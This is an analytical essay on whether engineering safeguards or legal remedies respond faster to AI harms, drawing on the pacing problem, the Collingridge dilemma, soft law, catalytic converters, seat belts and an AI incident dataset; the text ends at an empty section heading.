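# Do technical safeguards arrive faster than legal remedies for AI harms?

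## What it means for a safeguard or a legal remedy to arrive

When a new technology starts to hurt people, engineers can change the product so that it does less harm, and courts, regulators and legislatures can punish the people responsible, make them pay, or order them to behave differently. A common view is that engineers respond first, partly because legislation moves more slowly than technology (the "pacing problem"). If this were reliably true of AI, a government could reasonably leave much of the harm from AI systems to the companies that build them. But if it is true only when the dates being compared are chosen favourably, a government that relied on it would leave people unprotected for longer than it expected.

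A technical safeguard is a change to a product or system that prevents, limits or reveals a harm, such as the "suspected scam" label a phone shows when certain numbers call. A legal remedy, in the broad sense, is anything the law does about a harm: a court order, damages, a fine, a criminal charge, or a binding duty to prevent the harm. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. Nolo's *Remedy Definition* covers only the means of redressing an injury or enforcing a right in a legal action, which would leave out much AI legislation because it consists of duties that bind a company before anyone has sued. A rule that obliges phone companies to label scam calls combines the two categories, since the rule is a legal remedy and the label is a technical safeguard.

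### The legal vocabulary

The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a statute as a law passed by a legislature. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under powers a statute has given it. In the European Union, a regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive binds governments, which must then write its content into national law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation in the EU sense.

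Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, which usually means paying for it. Many laws require the injured person to prove that the defendant was careless, while others require proof only of the harm and its cause. The EU has had product liability rules for consumers since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and updated them in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. Under that version, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user) under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but it is not liable for money the agent loses.

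Damages are the money a losing defendant pays. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and is the quickest tool a court has. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, describes three common kinds. A judge can issue a temporary injunction in an emergency, sometimes without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while a case proceeds, and a permanent one usually follows a trial. To get an injunction before trial in the United States, a person must show that they will probably win the case, that money could not repair the injury, that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, and that the order would not undermine the public interest. Someone with a new kind of injury and no settled law to rely on may be unable to show that they will probably win.

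A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement, without a trial. One party often pays the other, and usually neither admits fault.

### The milestones

Safeguards and legal remedies both arrive in stages. Someone first proposes a safeguard, for instance in a research paper. It becomes *available* when it works well enough to use, whether or not anyone uses it. It is *deployed* once at least one company has switched it on in a product people use, and it is the *default* once it is on for nearly all users of nearly all major products without their asking. The last stage is evidence that it works in practice.

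A measure can be widely used without evidence that it works. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed studies of how long medical research takes to benefit patients. In one of their examples, doctors widely gave lidocaine preventively to heart attack patients for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective.

The earliest legal milestone is often the first use of existing law, when a regulator or an injured person applies a general statute, such as one on fraud or privacy, to the new technology. A new statute then has separate dates for when it is passed, comes into force and is first enforced. The last milestone is when a victim obtains relief.

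The AI Act shows how far apart these dates can be. It was proposed in April 2021 (Pi and Proctor, 2025, *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*) and became law in 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight bans on particular practices took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, follows in December 2026. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Counted from the proposal, the Act's arrival time is 46 months if measured to the first bans, 64 to the start of enforcement, or 88 to the last start date for high-risk duties.

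Announcements need a stricter rule because both companies and governments make them early. The dates for high-risk systems come from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The paper also proposes a test for when a government has responded. The response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded adjustment programme, or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The same test applies easily to engineering, where a filter arrives when users have it, not when a company promises to build it.

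Relief for victims is the milestone that is hardest to put a date on. In the year to June 2026, the median federal civil case ended 6.9 months after filing, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months, which is very slow compared with a software update, but trials are rare. Of the 355,243 cases in the U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* for the year to September 2025, only 1,462 ended at trial, about four in a thousand. Another 52,285 ended without any court action, at a median of 5.1 months. Some of those claimants will have settled for money and others will have given up, but the table doesn't show who was paid.

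Even the medians can change sharply in a year. The median for all civil cases is 6.9 months, but it was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because of a block of very old cases. A single district in northern Florida closed 148,428 cases in the year to September 2025, at a median of 47.7 months.

### Measuring the lag

The lag of a response is the date it reached a stated milestone minus the date the harm became publicly known. Without a stated milestone, the number means very little.

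In an invented case, criminals begin using AI to clone people's voices and phone their relatives asking for money. Newspapers report the scam in month 0. In month 6, one phone company switches on a warning for synthetic voices. In month 9, a regulator acts against a company that sells the cloning tool, under a decades-old consumer protection law. A new statute on voice cloning comes into force in month 24. By month 30, nearly all phones have the warning switched on. In month 48, a victim who sued receives money.

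| Which came first, and by how much? | Existing law first used (month 9) | Statute in force (month 24) | Victim receives money (month 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard first deployed (month 6)** | Safeguard, by 3 months | Safeguard, by 18 months | Safeguard, by 42 months |
| **Safeguard is the default (month 30)** | Law, by 21 months | Law, by 6 months | Safeguard, by 18 months |

The lead ranges from 42 months for engineering to 21 months for law, even though the case is the same in every cell.

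Comparisons are fairer when the safeguard and the legal remedy have similar reach. A warning on one company's phones protects that company's customers, and a regulator's first case binds one defendant, so the two are roughly comparable. A statute in force covers a whole country, at least on paper, so it is better compared with a safeguard that has become the default. The safeguard arrives three months earlier in the first comparison and six months later in the second. The 42-month lead comes from a less fair comparison, between one company's first safeguard and the end of a lawsuit.

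The starting date needs the same care. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 US federal documents on AI and found that several measures took more than a year, and up to 664 days, from proposal to enactment. It contrasts this with the less than 100 days between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Neither number is a lag in the sense above. The 664 days are counted from a proposal, for a provision on hydrology research fellowships that no victim was waiting for. A new model is not a safeguard either. The collection of documents also leaves out most general law, so it would miss a regulator's use of an old statute, which can be the fastest legal response.

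Medical research has already faced this confusion, over the often-repeated claim that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris and colleagues found three separate estimates of 17 years, each based on different points in the process. One added together results from studies of different phases. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers and concluded that the results were difficult to combine validly because researchers had almost never measured the same thing.

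### Two traps in the record

In most famous cases, the safeguard or remedy did arrive. Several of the medical studies also started from a success and worked backwards, and one began with papers that had more than 1,000 citations. Studies designed this way cannot include discoveries that were never put to use. Morris and colleagues cite researchers who instead followed projects from the day a hospital ethics committee in Australia approved them. The time to first publication ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 years for projects with positive results, and from 6.9 years to infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results.

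Some legal remedies never arrive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, an EU bill on compensation for harm that AI systems cause. Because the directive has no arrival date, a table of arrival times would omit it. The table would also omit safeguards that companies designed but never shipped, probably in larger numbers, because a failed bill leaves a public record and a shelved engineering project usually doesn't. If so, the table would be biased in favor of safeguards. Starting with a list of harms and writing "nothing after 40 months" wherever nothing arrived would partly correct this bias.

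Dates can also mislead about cause. A company may add a safeguard before a law applies because it expects that law. The European Commission encourages this through its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations early. Suppose a company joined in 2025 and added human checks to a system whose legal duties begin in December 2027. A timeline would show the safeguard more than two years ahead of the law, even if the company would have done nothing without the Act. Finding out whether the law prompted the safeguard takes evidence of motive, or a comparison with places where the company expected no such law.

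### Prevention, deterrence and compensation

Technical safeguards and legal remedies do only some of the same work, which limits any comparison of their speed. Prevention stops a harm before it happens. Deterrence discourages people from causing harm by making them fear the consequences. Compensation gives something, usually money, to a person who has already suffered. Courts can pursue all three. An injunction prevents harm, and Merriam-Webster's legal entry for *injunction* contrasts it with compensation for an injury that has already occurred. Punitive damages, fines and prison sentences are meant to punish and deter, while compensatory damages pay for the loss.

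A safeguard mainly prevents harm. It can also deter criminals a little, if it makes them easier to trace or leaves them so few targets that the scam becomes unprofitable. It cannot compensate victims. In the invented case, the warning that arrives in month 6 does not help someone who sent money to a scammer posing as their grandson in month 2. The phone company might refund that customer out of goodwill, but the refund would be separate from the safeguard. At most, a safeguard can help past victims prove a claim, for instance through a log showing that the voice was synthetic.

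Pi and Proctor build their case for redress on this gap. They accept the value of prevention but argue that even the strictest measures cannot prevent all harm from malicious users, careless deployment or unforeseen behaviour. The injured person then has to realise that an AI system was involved, start a claim, find the right body to hear it, collect evidence and deal with the decision. Each step can take time, money and expertise that marginalised people often lack, and Pi and Proctor point out that AI harms often fall hardest on these people.

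Critics of the first draft of the AI Act said it had no robust route for complaints and redress. Later drafts added a right to complain to the authorities that supervise the market and a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Neither right provides compensation. Injured Europeans must still seek it under the revised product liability rules where they apply, and under each country's ordinary law of fault where they don't.

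## The view that engineering comes first

People who want engineers to lead the response to harmful technology usually start from the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes very quick improvements in computing power, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower in recent decades. Larry Downes, who writes about business and technology, summarized the problem in a 2009 book: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption*, 2011).

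Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the pacing problem and Downes's line to argue for lighter regulation. In a 2018 post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer gives three causes of the gap: digital inventions build on one another as computing gets cheaper, the public soon expects the new tools and resists losing them, and American government adapts badly because it patches old rules instead of clearing them away. Thierer adds that the gap can look more like a "pacing benefit" to people who favour innovation.

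More recently, Dickinson (2026) argued in *Law Proofing the Future* that early statutes do damage. Dickinson traces a pattern from the printing press to chatbots in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The resulting rules tend to protect established companies and outlast the conditions that prompted them.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

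1. Engineers can change code in days.
2. Legislation takes years, because it needs evidence, a coalition and careful drafting.
3. Technology changes exponentially, so the distance between it and the law keeps growing.
4. Rules written early misdescribe the technology and are hard to correct.
5. Non-binding norms, such as industry standards, can guide companies in the meantime without these drawbacks.

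Engineering and non-binding norms should therefore lead, and new statutes should come late, if at all.

The premises about code, legislation and exponential change concern speed, while the premise about early rules concerns their quality and would still hold if a legislature could pass a statute overnight. The case for non-binding norms relies on both kinds of premise, since people can write such norms quickly and revise them easily.

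The right response depends on whether the problem is slow law or bad early rules. If law is too slow, governments could speed it up or slow the technology down. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) takes this view, proposing faster rulemaking and asking policymakers to explore an emergency brake on highly capable AI. But faster rulemaking would make things worse if the problem is that early rules are bad.

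People who hold this view often begin by arguing about how fast law moves and end by arguing about whether the rules are good. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that AI is outpacing legislatures, but they respond to complaints about slow courts by saying that slowness can be a virtue. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, likewise thinks people misread the gap between technology and law, because changing the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told Congress that more than 900 AI-related bills had appeared across the United States by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He asked for a temporary ban on certain new AI rules, with existing law still in force. That is a reasonable request from someone who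 thinks the new rules would be bad, but it reflects a concern that law will arrive too soon.

The view has influenced Washington, but its hold there is not secure. *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, a May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that the Trump administration was retreating from a light-touch position only a couple of months old, and that some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug.

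### How fast code changes and how slowly law does

The premise about code is strongest for software that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change the product for every user at once, see the results and change it again the following week. Spam filtering is the usual example.

The obvious objection is that a fix made in days may be partial. It may catch one wording of a harmful request and miss the next, and at first it protects only one company's customers. A defender can answer that partial protection this week helps the people it covers more than full protection in four years would, and that the company can keep improving the fix. This is a good answer if the company does keep improving it, but a company may put off a change even when the code is easy to change.

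There is plenty of evidence that legislation is slow, though some of the favourite examples are weaker than they look. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology in 2021, but that is a delay only if people were suffering a harm that a statute would have addressed, and the example includes no such harm. Thierer cites the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft, which ended in a modest settlement while rival browsers, in Thierer's account, overtook the case. However, the settlement came in 2001, before Firefox (2004) and Chrome (2008), so the market responded more slowly than the law did.

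A more serious objection is that legislatures are slow partly on purpose. Hearings, votes and consultations give people a say in the rules that will bind them. Emborg concedes that giving the European Commission wide powers to amend the AI Act would somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy. In *Runaway Technology*, which argues that law can keep up, Fairfield notes that lawyers and judges often wait years for a technology to mature because they think acting earlier would be a mistake.

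The best reply is Marchant's claim that legal institutions have slowed down, which their original design can't explain. Dickinson describes how American agencies now must complete cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessments and executive review, and write even routine rules with future lawsuits in mind. But legislators, presidents and judges added those steps deliberately too. Lawmaking is therefore slower than it used to be, but it remains unclear how much of the delay should be removed.

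### Whether "exponential" means anything

People who call technological growth exponential rarely say what is doubling at regular intervals, but Thierer gives figures. The price of carrying data across the internet fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, halving about every 14 months. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. These are input prices. They don't measure how fast harms spread or safeguards improve, and cheaper computing helps scammers as well as the companies trying to stop them.

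Emborg's figures are more relevant because they count people exposed to a product. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Three very successful products can't establish a trend, but they suggest that a harmful feature can now reach a huge number of people before anyone, including the company's own engineers, has responded.

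A defender can say that the argument only needs the technology to change much faster than the law, not to grow exponentially. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that institutions are bad at recognising steady, rapid growth. For example, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or decline while solar was growing by roughly 25% a year.

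These points support the claim that law falls behind technology, but not the further claim that safeguards keep up with it, which the whole view depends on. A filter designed around last year's model can go out of date for the same reason as a statute drafted around it. Engineers can replace the filter sooner. This is an advantage, but its length has to be estimated from dated cases rather than inferred from Moore's Law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power.

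### Rules written too early

The argument against early statutes is that legislators can't know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, and that bad rules are difficult to remove. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because companies build their business around them and new interests form to defend them. A bad rule in one large market can also spread to others. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and the health harms of the flame-retardant chemicals used to meet it became clear only later.

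Their AI example is the compute threshold, which imposes extra duties on any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act both used one. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but as training runs grow, many more models exceed the threshold. The amount of computing may also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

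Dickinson's most detailed example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers. It punished people who "exceed authorized access" to certain government systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to essentially any computer connected to the internet. Once ordinary employees had such computers, someone who checked personal email at work against company policy had arguably broken a federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, 35 years after the original act and 25 after the amendment. The case involved a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons. The Court held that the statute covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, not those who misuse information they are allowed to see.

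This is good evidence that statutes are hard to correct, but it is less clear that legislating early caused the trouble. Much of it came from vague wording and from an amendment ten years later that widened the act. Yet Dickinson's first recommendation is that lawmakers "default to generality". Dickinson could fairly answer that the act was still tied to one technology, and that its meaning shifted as computers spread.

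Legislators can also plan for change. A sunset clause makes a statute expire unless the legislature renews it, and a sunrise clause delays it until, for instance, the regulator has the expertise to enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend both, but doubt that legislators will use them well, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Marchant and colleagues' book gives this doubt some support, since legislators often renew expiring rules without much reconsideration. The book also describes a mistake that Congress could have avoided through better drafting, without any foresight about technology. Congress tied certain clean-air requirements to the existing ozone standard, in a statute that also required regulators to update the standard periodically.

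Winter and Bullock make the most useful objection, because they agree that early, detailed rules usually go wrong. They worry that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so one that begins only when the harm is unmistakable will be too late to respond sensibly. They recommend building the capacity to regulate now and mostly holding back the rules. This defeats the case for simply waiting, but leaves most of Dickinson's criticism of premature statutes intact.

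Dickinson's selection of historical examples is also a problem, because it includes panics over magazines, novels, comic books and elevators. A history that starts from overreactions will find that early intervention was an overreaction. Medical studies that start from successes have the same flaw. A fair test would start from a list of new technologies and include both the early rules that worked and those that didn't. Even if Dickinson's criticism of early intervention is right, the proposed alternative is for courts to apply existing law, which gives no particular priority to engineers.

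### The Collingridge dilemma

The older and more general version of the quality argument comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In a technology's early stages, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become slow and expensive because businesses and habits have formed around the technology.

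This dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though Thierer treats it as almost a restatement of it. Even a legislature that could draft any bill perfectly and pass it in an afternoon would not know what to put in the bill early on, and would still face people who depend on the technology later. Engineers face the same dilemma, since they can't design a safeguard against a harm that nobody has noticed.

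Engineers may be able to fix AI systems more easily than physical products. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas a car maker can't replace every exhaust pipe overnight. This is probably the best argument for letting engineering lead on AI. It fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't change the copies that other people hold.

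The dilemma is also less severe than its strongest wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience with environmental, health and safety risks, and concludes that history refutes the claim that control is impossible. Regulation often came late (millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up), but it did catch up. Coal power was deeply entrenched, yet tighter controls cut the estimated annual deaths from its pollution in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article even counts civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of the dilemma, as a success, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and a small number of competent organisations ran the plants.

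The successes mostly involved familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, or systems with precaution built in. Control was harder where the mechanism was new, the harm depended heavily on people's behavior, or the technology was a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two, so the record on air pollution may be too encouraging a guide.

Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could reverse if they turned out to be wrong. He did not conclude that governments should leave technology alone. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer to it. His advice favours a statute with an expiry date as much as a filter that a company can adjust.

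### Non-binding norms

The non-binding part of the programme is usually called soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines soft law as measures that create substantial expectations but are not directly enforced by government, including guidelines, codes of conduct and private technical standards. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that agencies are overwhelmed and that soft law is already the "new normal", particularly for social media, where the First Amendment's protection of speech limits what the US government can require. Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer (2019), in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, expect it to become the norm for a great many technologies.

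The main objection to soft law is that companies can ignore it, and the best evidence for this comes from a supporter, Marchant. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez assembled 634 AI soft-law programmes, all published by the end of 2019, according to *Soft Law 2.0*. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would do what they promised. According to a chapter on codes of conduct in Marchant and colleagues' book, the codes mostly wrote down what practitioners already did.

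Marchant replies that soft law can work when someone other than the government enforces it. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research that doesn't follow agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore guidelines, and courts can treat a well-established guideline as the standard a careful company should meet. But Marchant also says that companies cooperate partly to avoid formal regulation. Dickinson makes the same point about the American comics industry, which adopted its "voluntary" code in 1954 only under threat of government action. If soft law works partly because companies expect binding law otherwise, it can't fully replace binding law. Marchant adds that AI is an especially hard case, because following some guidelines would mean giving up profitable products, such as ways of manipulating people.

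Soft law is also not engineering, and publishing a guideline that recommends a filter doesn't count as deploying one.

### What would count against the view

The view predicts that statutes will be slow, so slow statutes don't count against it. Evidence against its claim about speed would include cases where a regulator or a victim used existing law before any company had deployed a safeguard, or where a statute was in force before the safeguard became the default. A long delay between a safeguard becoming available and being deployed would also count, especially if it ended soon after a lawsuit or a new statute, because that would suggest that engineering time was not the main cause. The clearest evidence would be a company turning on a safeguard only in jurisdictions where the law required it.

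The view's claim about quality would be weaker if early, technology-specific statutes often stayed useful as the technology changed, or if legislatures usually corrected them within a few years. Its claim about soft law would be weaker if companies that signed a code behaved no better than companies that didn't. A defender who responds to an example of a late safeguard by saying that a statute would have been worse is now arguing about quality rather than speed, and needs evidence about the statute.

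## The view that safeguards wait for legal pressure

People who doubt that safeguards come first usually begin by arguing that a company has little reason to spend money preventing harm it doesn't bear. In their view, how quickly engineers can change a product matters only if their employer pays them to do it. An available safeguard can therefore go unused for years, until a lawsuit, a fine or a mandate (a statute or regulation that requires a safeguard or a safety result) makes the harm expensive for the company.

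### Harm that falls on outsiders

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the transaction that caused it. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company 10 and prevent harm that would cost outsiders 50 and the company 4, for instance through complaints and lost sales. Society as a whole would gain 44 from the safeguard. The company would lose 6, so if it considers only its own finances, it will leave the safeguard out, even if its engineers could add it immediately.

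Legal pressure shifts some of the harm to outsiders onto the company. If the company expects to pay a share *s* of that harm in damages, the safeguard pays for itself when 50*s* + 4 is more than 10, or when *s* is above 12%. Courts can therefore change the company's decision without compensating every victim. The size of the fine needed to change that decision depends on the chance of getting caught. The company saves 6 by leaving the safeguard out, so if a regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 24. A mandate also helps when companies compete on price, because a company that adds the safeguard alone takes on a cost that its rivals avoid.

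Under this argument, companies can still act before the law does. If engineers cut the cost of the safeguard from 10 to 3, the company gains 1 by adding it, even without legal pressure. Safeguards should therefore come early where they are cheap or where the harm damages the company's own business, and late elsewhere.

### Catalytic converters

Nearly all the harm from a car's exhaust falls on people other than its driver. A driver who paid extra for a cleaner car would still breathe everyone else's fumes, so neither buyers nor carmakers had much reason to spend money on the problem. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. They settled the case that year without admitting wrongdoing.

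The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers did not yet know how to do this in a car they could sell. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing because it sets a standard and a deadline that the industry can meet only by inventing the means. The main result was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns the pollutants into less harmful gases. Most new American cars had one by the 1975 model year, about five years after the statute.

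The engineer Eugène Houdry had developed converters for cars in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined them. Regulators removed that obstacle by requiring large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, which no single carmaker could have arranged. Regulators and Congress later postponed the full standards for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide to 1980 and 1981, and Congress relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. Even so, carmakers probably would not have fitted converters to nearly every car in the 1970s without the Act.

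### Seat belts

Seat belts are a less clear example, because the person hurt in a crash is often the customer, who could have bought a belt. The medical case for belts was public by the mid-1950s. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, describes a Cornell University study that the insurer Liberty Mutual and a belt manufacturer requested in 1951. The study, published in December 1954, found that people thrown out of a car had more than double the risk of significant injury. Many drivers had believed that being thrown out was safer. The American Medical Association had already asked carmakers in June 1954 to consider fitting belts to every car.

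Ford offered seat belts as a $9 option on its 1956 models, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. One buyer in seven ordered them, far more than Ford had expected. General Motors tried to discourage belts, and Ford soon dropped its safety campaign. Ronan judges that this delayed action on car safety for almost a decade. Federal rules required belts in the front seats of all new cars from 1968.

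Installing seat belts in cars did not get most people to wear them. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, a history of belt campaigns, puts use among American drivers at about 11% in 1979, after years of advertising. In December 1984, New York became the first state to require drivers to wear belts. Surveys reported by the CDC, the US public health agency, found that use there rose from 16% before the law to 57% three months after it took effect, then fell to 46% after nine months. Across the country, use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, while 31 states passed such laws. In Australia, use rose from just over 20% to about 75% after states began passing belt laws in 1970.

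The laws probably don't explain the whole American increase. In 1987, the road safety agency NHTSA observed drivers in 19 cities and found that 49.8% wore belts where a law required it and 29.8% where none did. Even the lower figure was about double the 1984 average, so publicity or changing habits must have contributed. States that passed laws early may also have had drivers who were more willing to wear belts. But a gap of 20 percentage points is large, and later changes in enforcement also suggest that laws raised belt use. When states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, use typically rose by more than 10 points quite quickly.

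Carmakers paid for much of the campaign for state seat belt laws. In July 1984 the transport department ruled that they would have to install automatic protection, such as air bags, unless states covering two-thirds of the population required people to wear belts. The industry then funded a group called Traffic Safety Now, which the National Academies describe as the main stimulus behind nearly all the state laws after New York's. Legal pressure worked, but partly by pushing companies to lobby for a duty on drivers instead of on themselves.

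Seat belt use in the United States did not reach 50 percent until about 1990, some 34 years after Ford offered belts as a $9 option. The delay led to more deaths, since seat belts saved an estimated 329,715 lives in the country between 1960 and 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. An AI safety setting that users have to find and switch on could also go unused.

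### What follows when AI systems cause harm

Seat belts and catalytic converters are famous because the safeguard eventually arrived, but a fair comparison also needs harms for which none did. For AI, *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, comes closer to providing such a list. They took all 1,060 complete entries that volunteers had submitted by December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. After reading through the entries, they studied 200 closely and identified ten kinds of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to identify which responses had occurred in each incident, based on its summary and linked news articles. To test the model, human coders checked 20 cases for each kind of response.

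| Response | Incidents (of 1,060) | Share | Model's accuracy on checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | 85% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | 80% |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 | 17% | 95% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | 90% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 11% | 95% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% | 80% |
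| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | 85% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | 95% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | 80% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | 85% |

The most common response was a public statement, such as an apology or a denial. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes. The 79 changes of law or policy include companies' own policies. Regulators and other public bodies were responsible for 54 of them, so new public rules followed at most about 5% of incidents.

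For most incidents, the repository records neither a technical safeguard nor a legal remedy. This finding is fairly secure despite imperfect coding. If the model missed a design change in one in twenty of the 948 incidents recorded without one, the number of design changes would rise from 112 to 159. Even if the number doubled, about four incidents in five would still have none. But such errors make it unwise to read much into small differences, such as the gap between 112 design changes and 79 changes of law or policy.

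The sample also favours prominent cases, because the repository depends mainly on news reports, and it omits faults that companies fix quietly. Recent incidents had little time to lead to a verdict or a statute before December 2024. Some entries concern controversies in which nobody suffered an injury that a court would recognise, so the lack of compensation in those cases isn't a failure of law.

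The counts also show only how often a design change or a lawsuit followed an incident, not which came first, how long each took, or whether one led to the other. The paper's two accounts of one change illustrate the difficulty. In one place, Xiao and colleagues write that TikTok added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained. In another, they list the change as following a €750,000 fine from the Dutch data protection authority for not having one.

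The figures are at least consistent with the externality argument. If companies paid for outsiders' harm in 6% of cases, the share that ended in compensation, the company in the numerical example would expect to pay 3. Adding its own 4 gives 7, which is still less than the 10 the safeguard costs. This is only an illustration, since the real chance of paying differs greatly between harms and fines add to the bill.

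### The case against half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, has made the best-known version of this argument for AI. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, he predicts that industry will take everything it can in developing AI and that people will get used to it. *Against AI Half Measures*, which Hartzog, Richards and colleagues published in the Florida Law Review in January 2026, applies this argument to the safeguards that companies and legislators most often propose. It calls measures half measures if they are too weak to deal with the risks of AI, and gives four examples: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethical principles, and giving individuals control over their data.

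They object to each measure for a different reason. Transparency doesn't help if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Individual control fails because companies design the choices, and people end up clicking "I agree". Companies readily promise to avoid practices that aren't part of their business model but stay silent about the ones that make money. The objection to technical improvement would hold even if companies acted quickly and paid for everything, because fixing a system's faults doesn't prevent the harm that comes from its intended use. For example, a facial recognition system that works equally well on every face is fairer, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to track people.

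Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to set substantive limits. They propose a duty of care, which would require companies to guard against foreseeable harm, and a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to design products or use personal data in ways that seriously conflict with users' interests. They would add liability for harmful design, a right for individuals to sue, and bans on some practices, such as emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing. They also support weaker measures, such as audits and bias testing, as long as enforceable rules back them up.

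Their essay supports its argument about incentives with examples but doesn't measure how often voluntary safeguards fail. The argument is most persuasive where a safeguard would reduce the company's revenue. The risk of losing revenue may help explain why developers built watermarks for AI-written text but didn't release them, and why chatbot companies added some safety features only after families sued.

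A statute can also be a half measure. New York City requires employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring and to publish the results of an audit, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't require them to correct the discrimination an audit finds. In the numerical example, such a law would add a small paperwork cost and leave the company's reasons for fixing the problem almost unchanged. Connecticut's Senate passed a stronger bill in 2024, which included a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, but the bill died when the governor threatened to veto it.

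### Pressure without law

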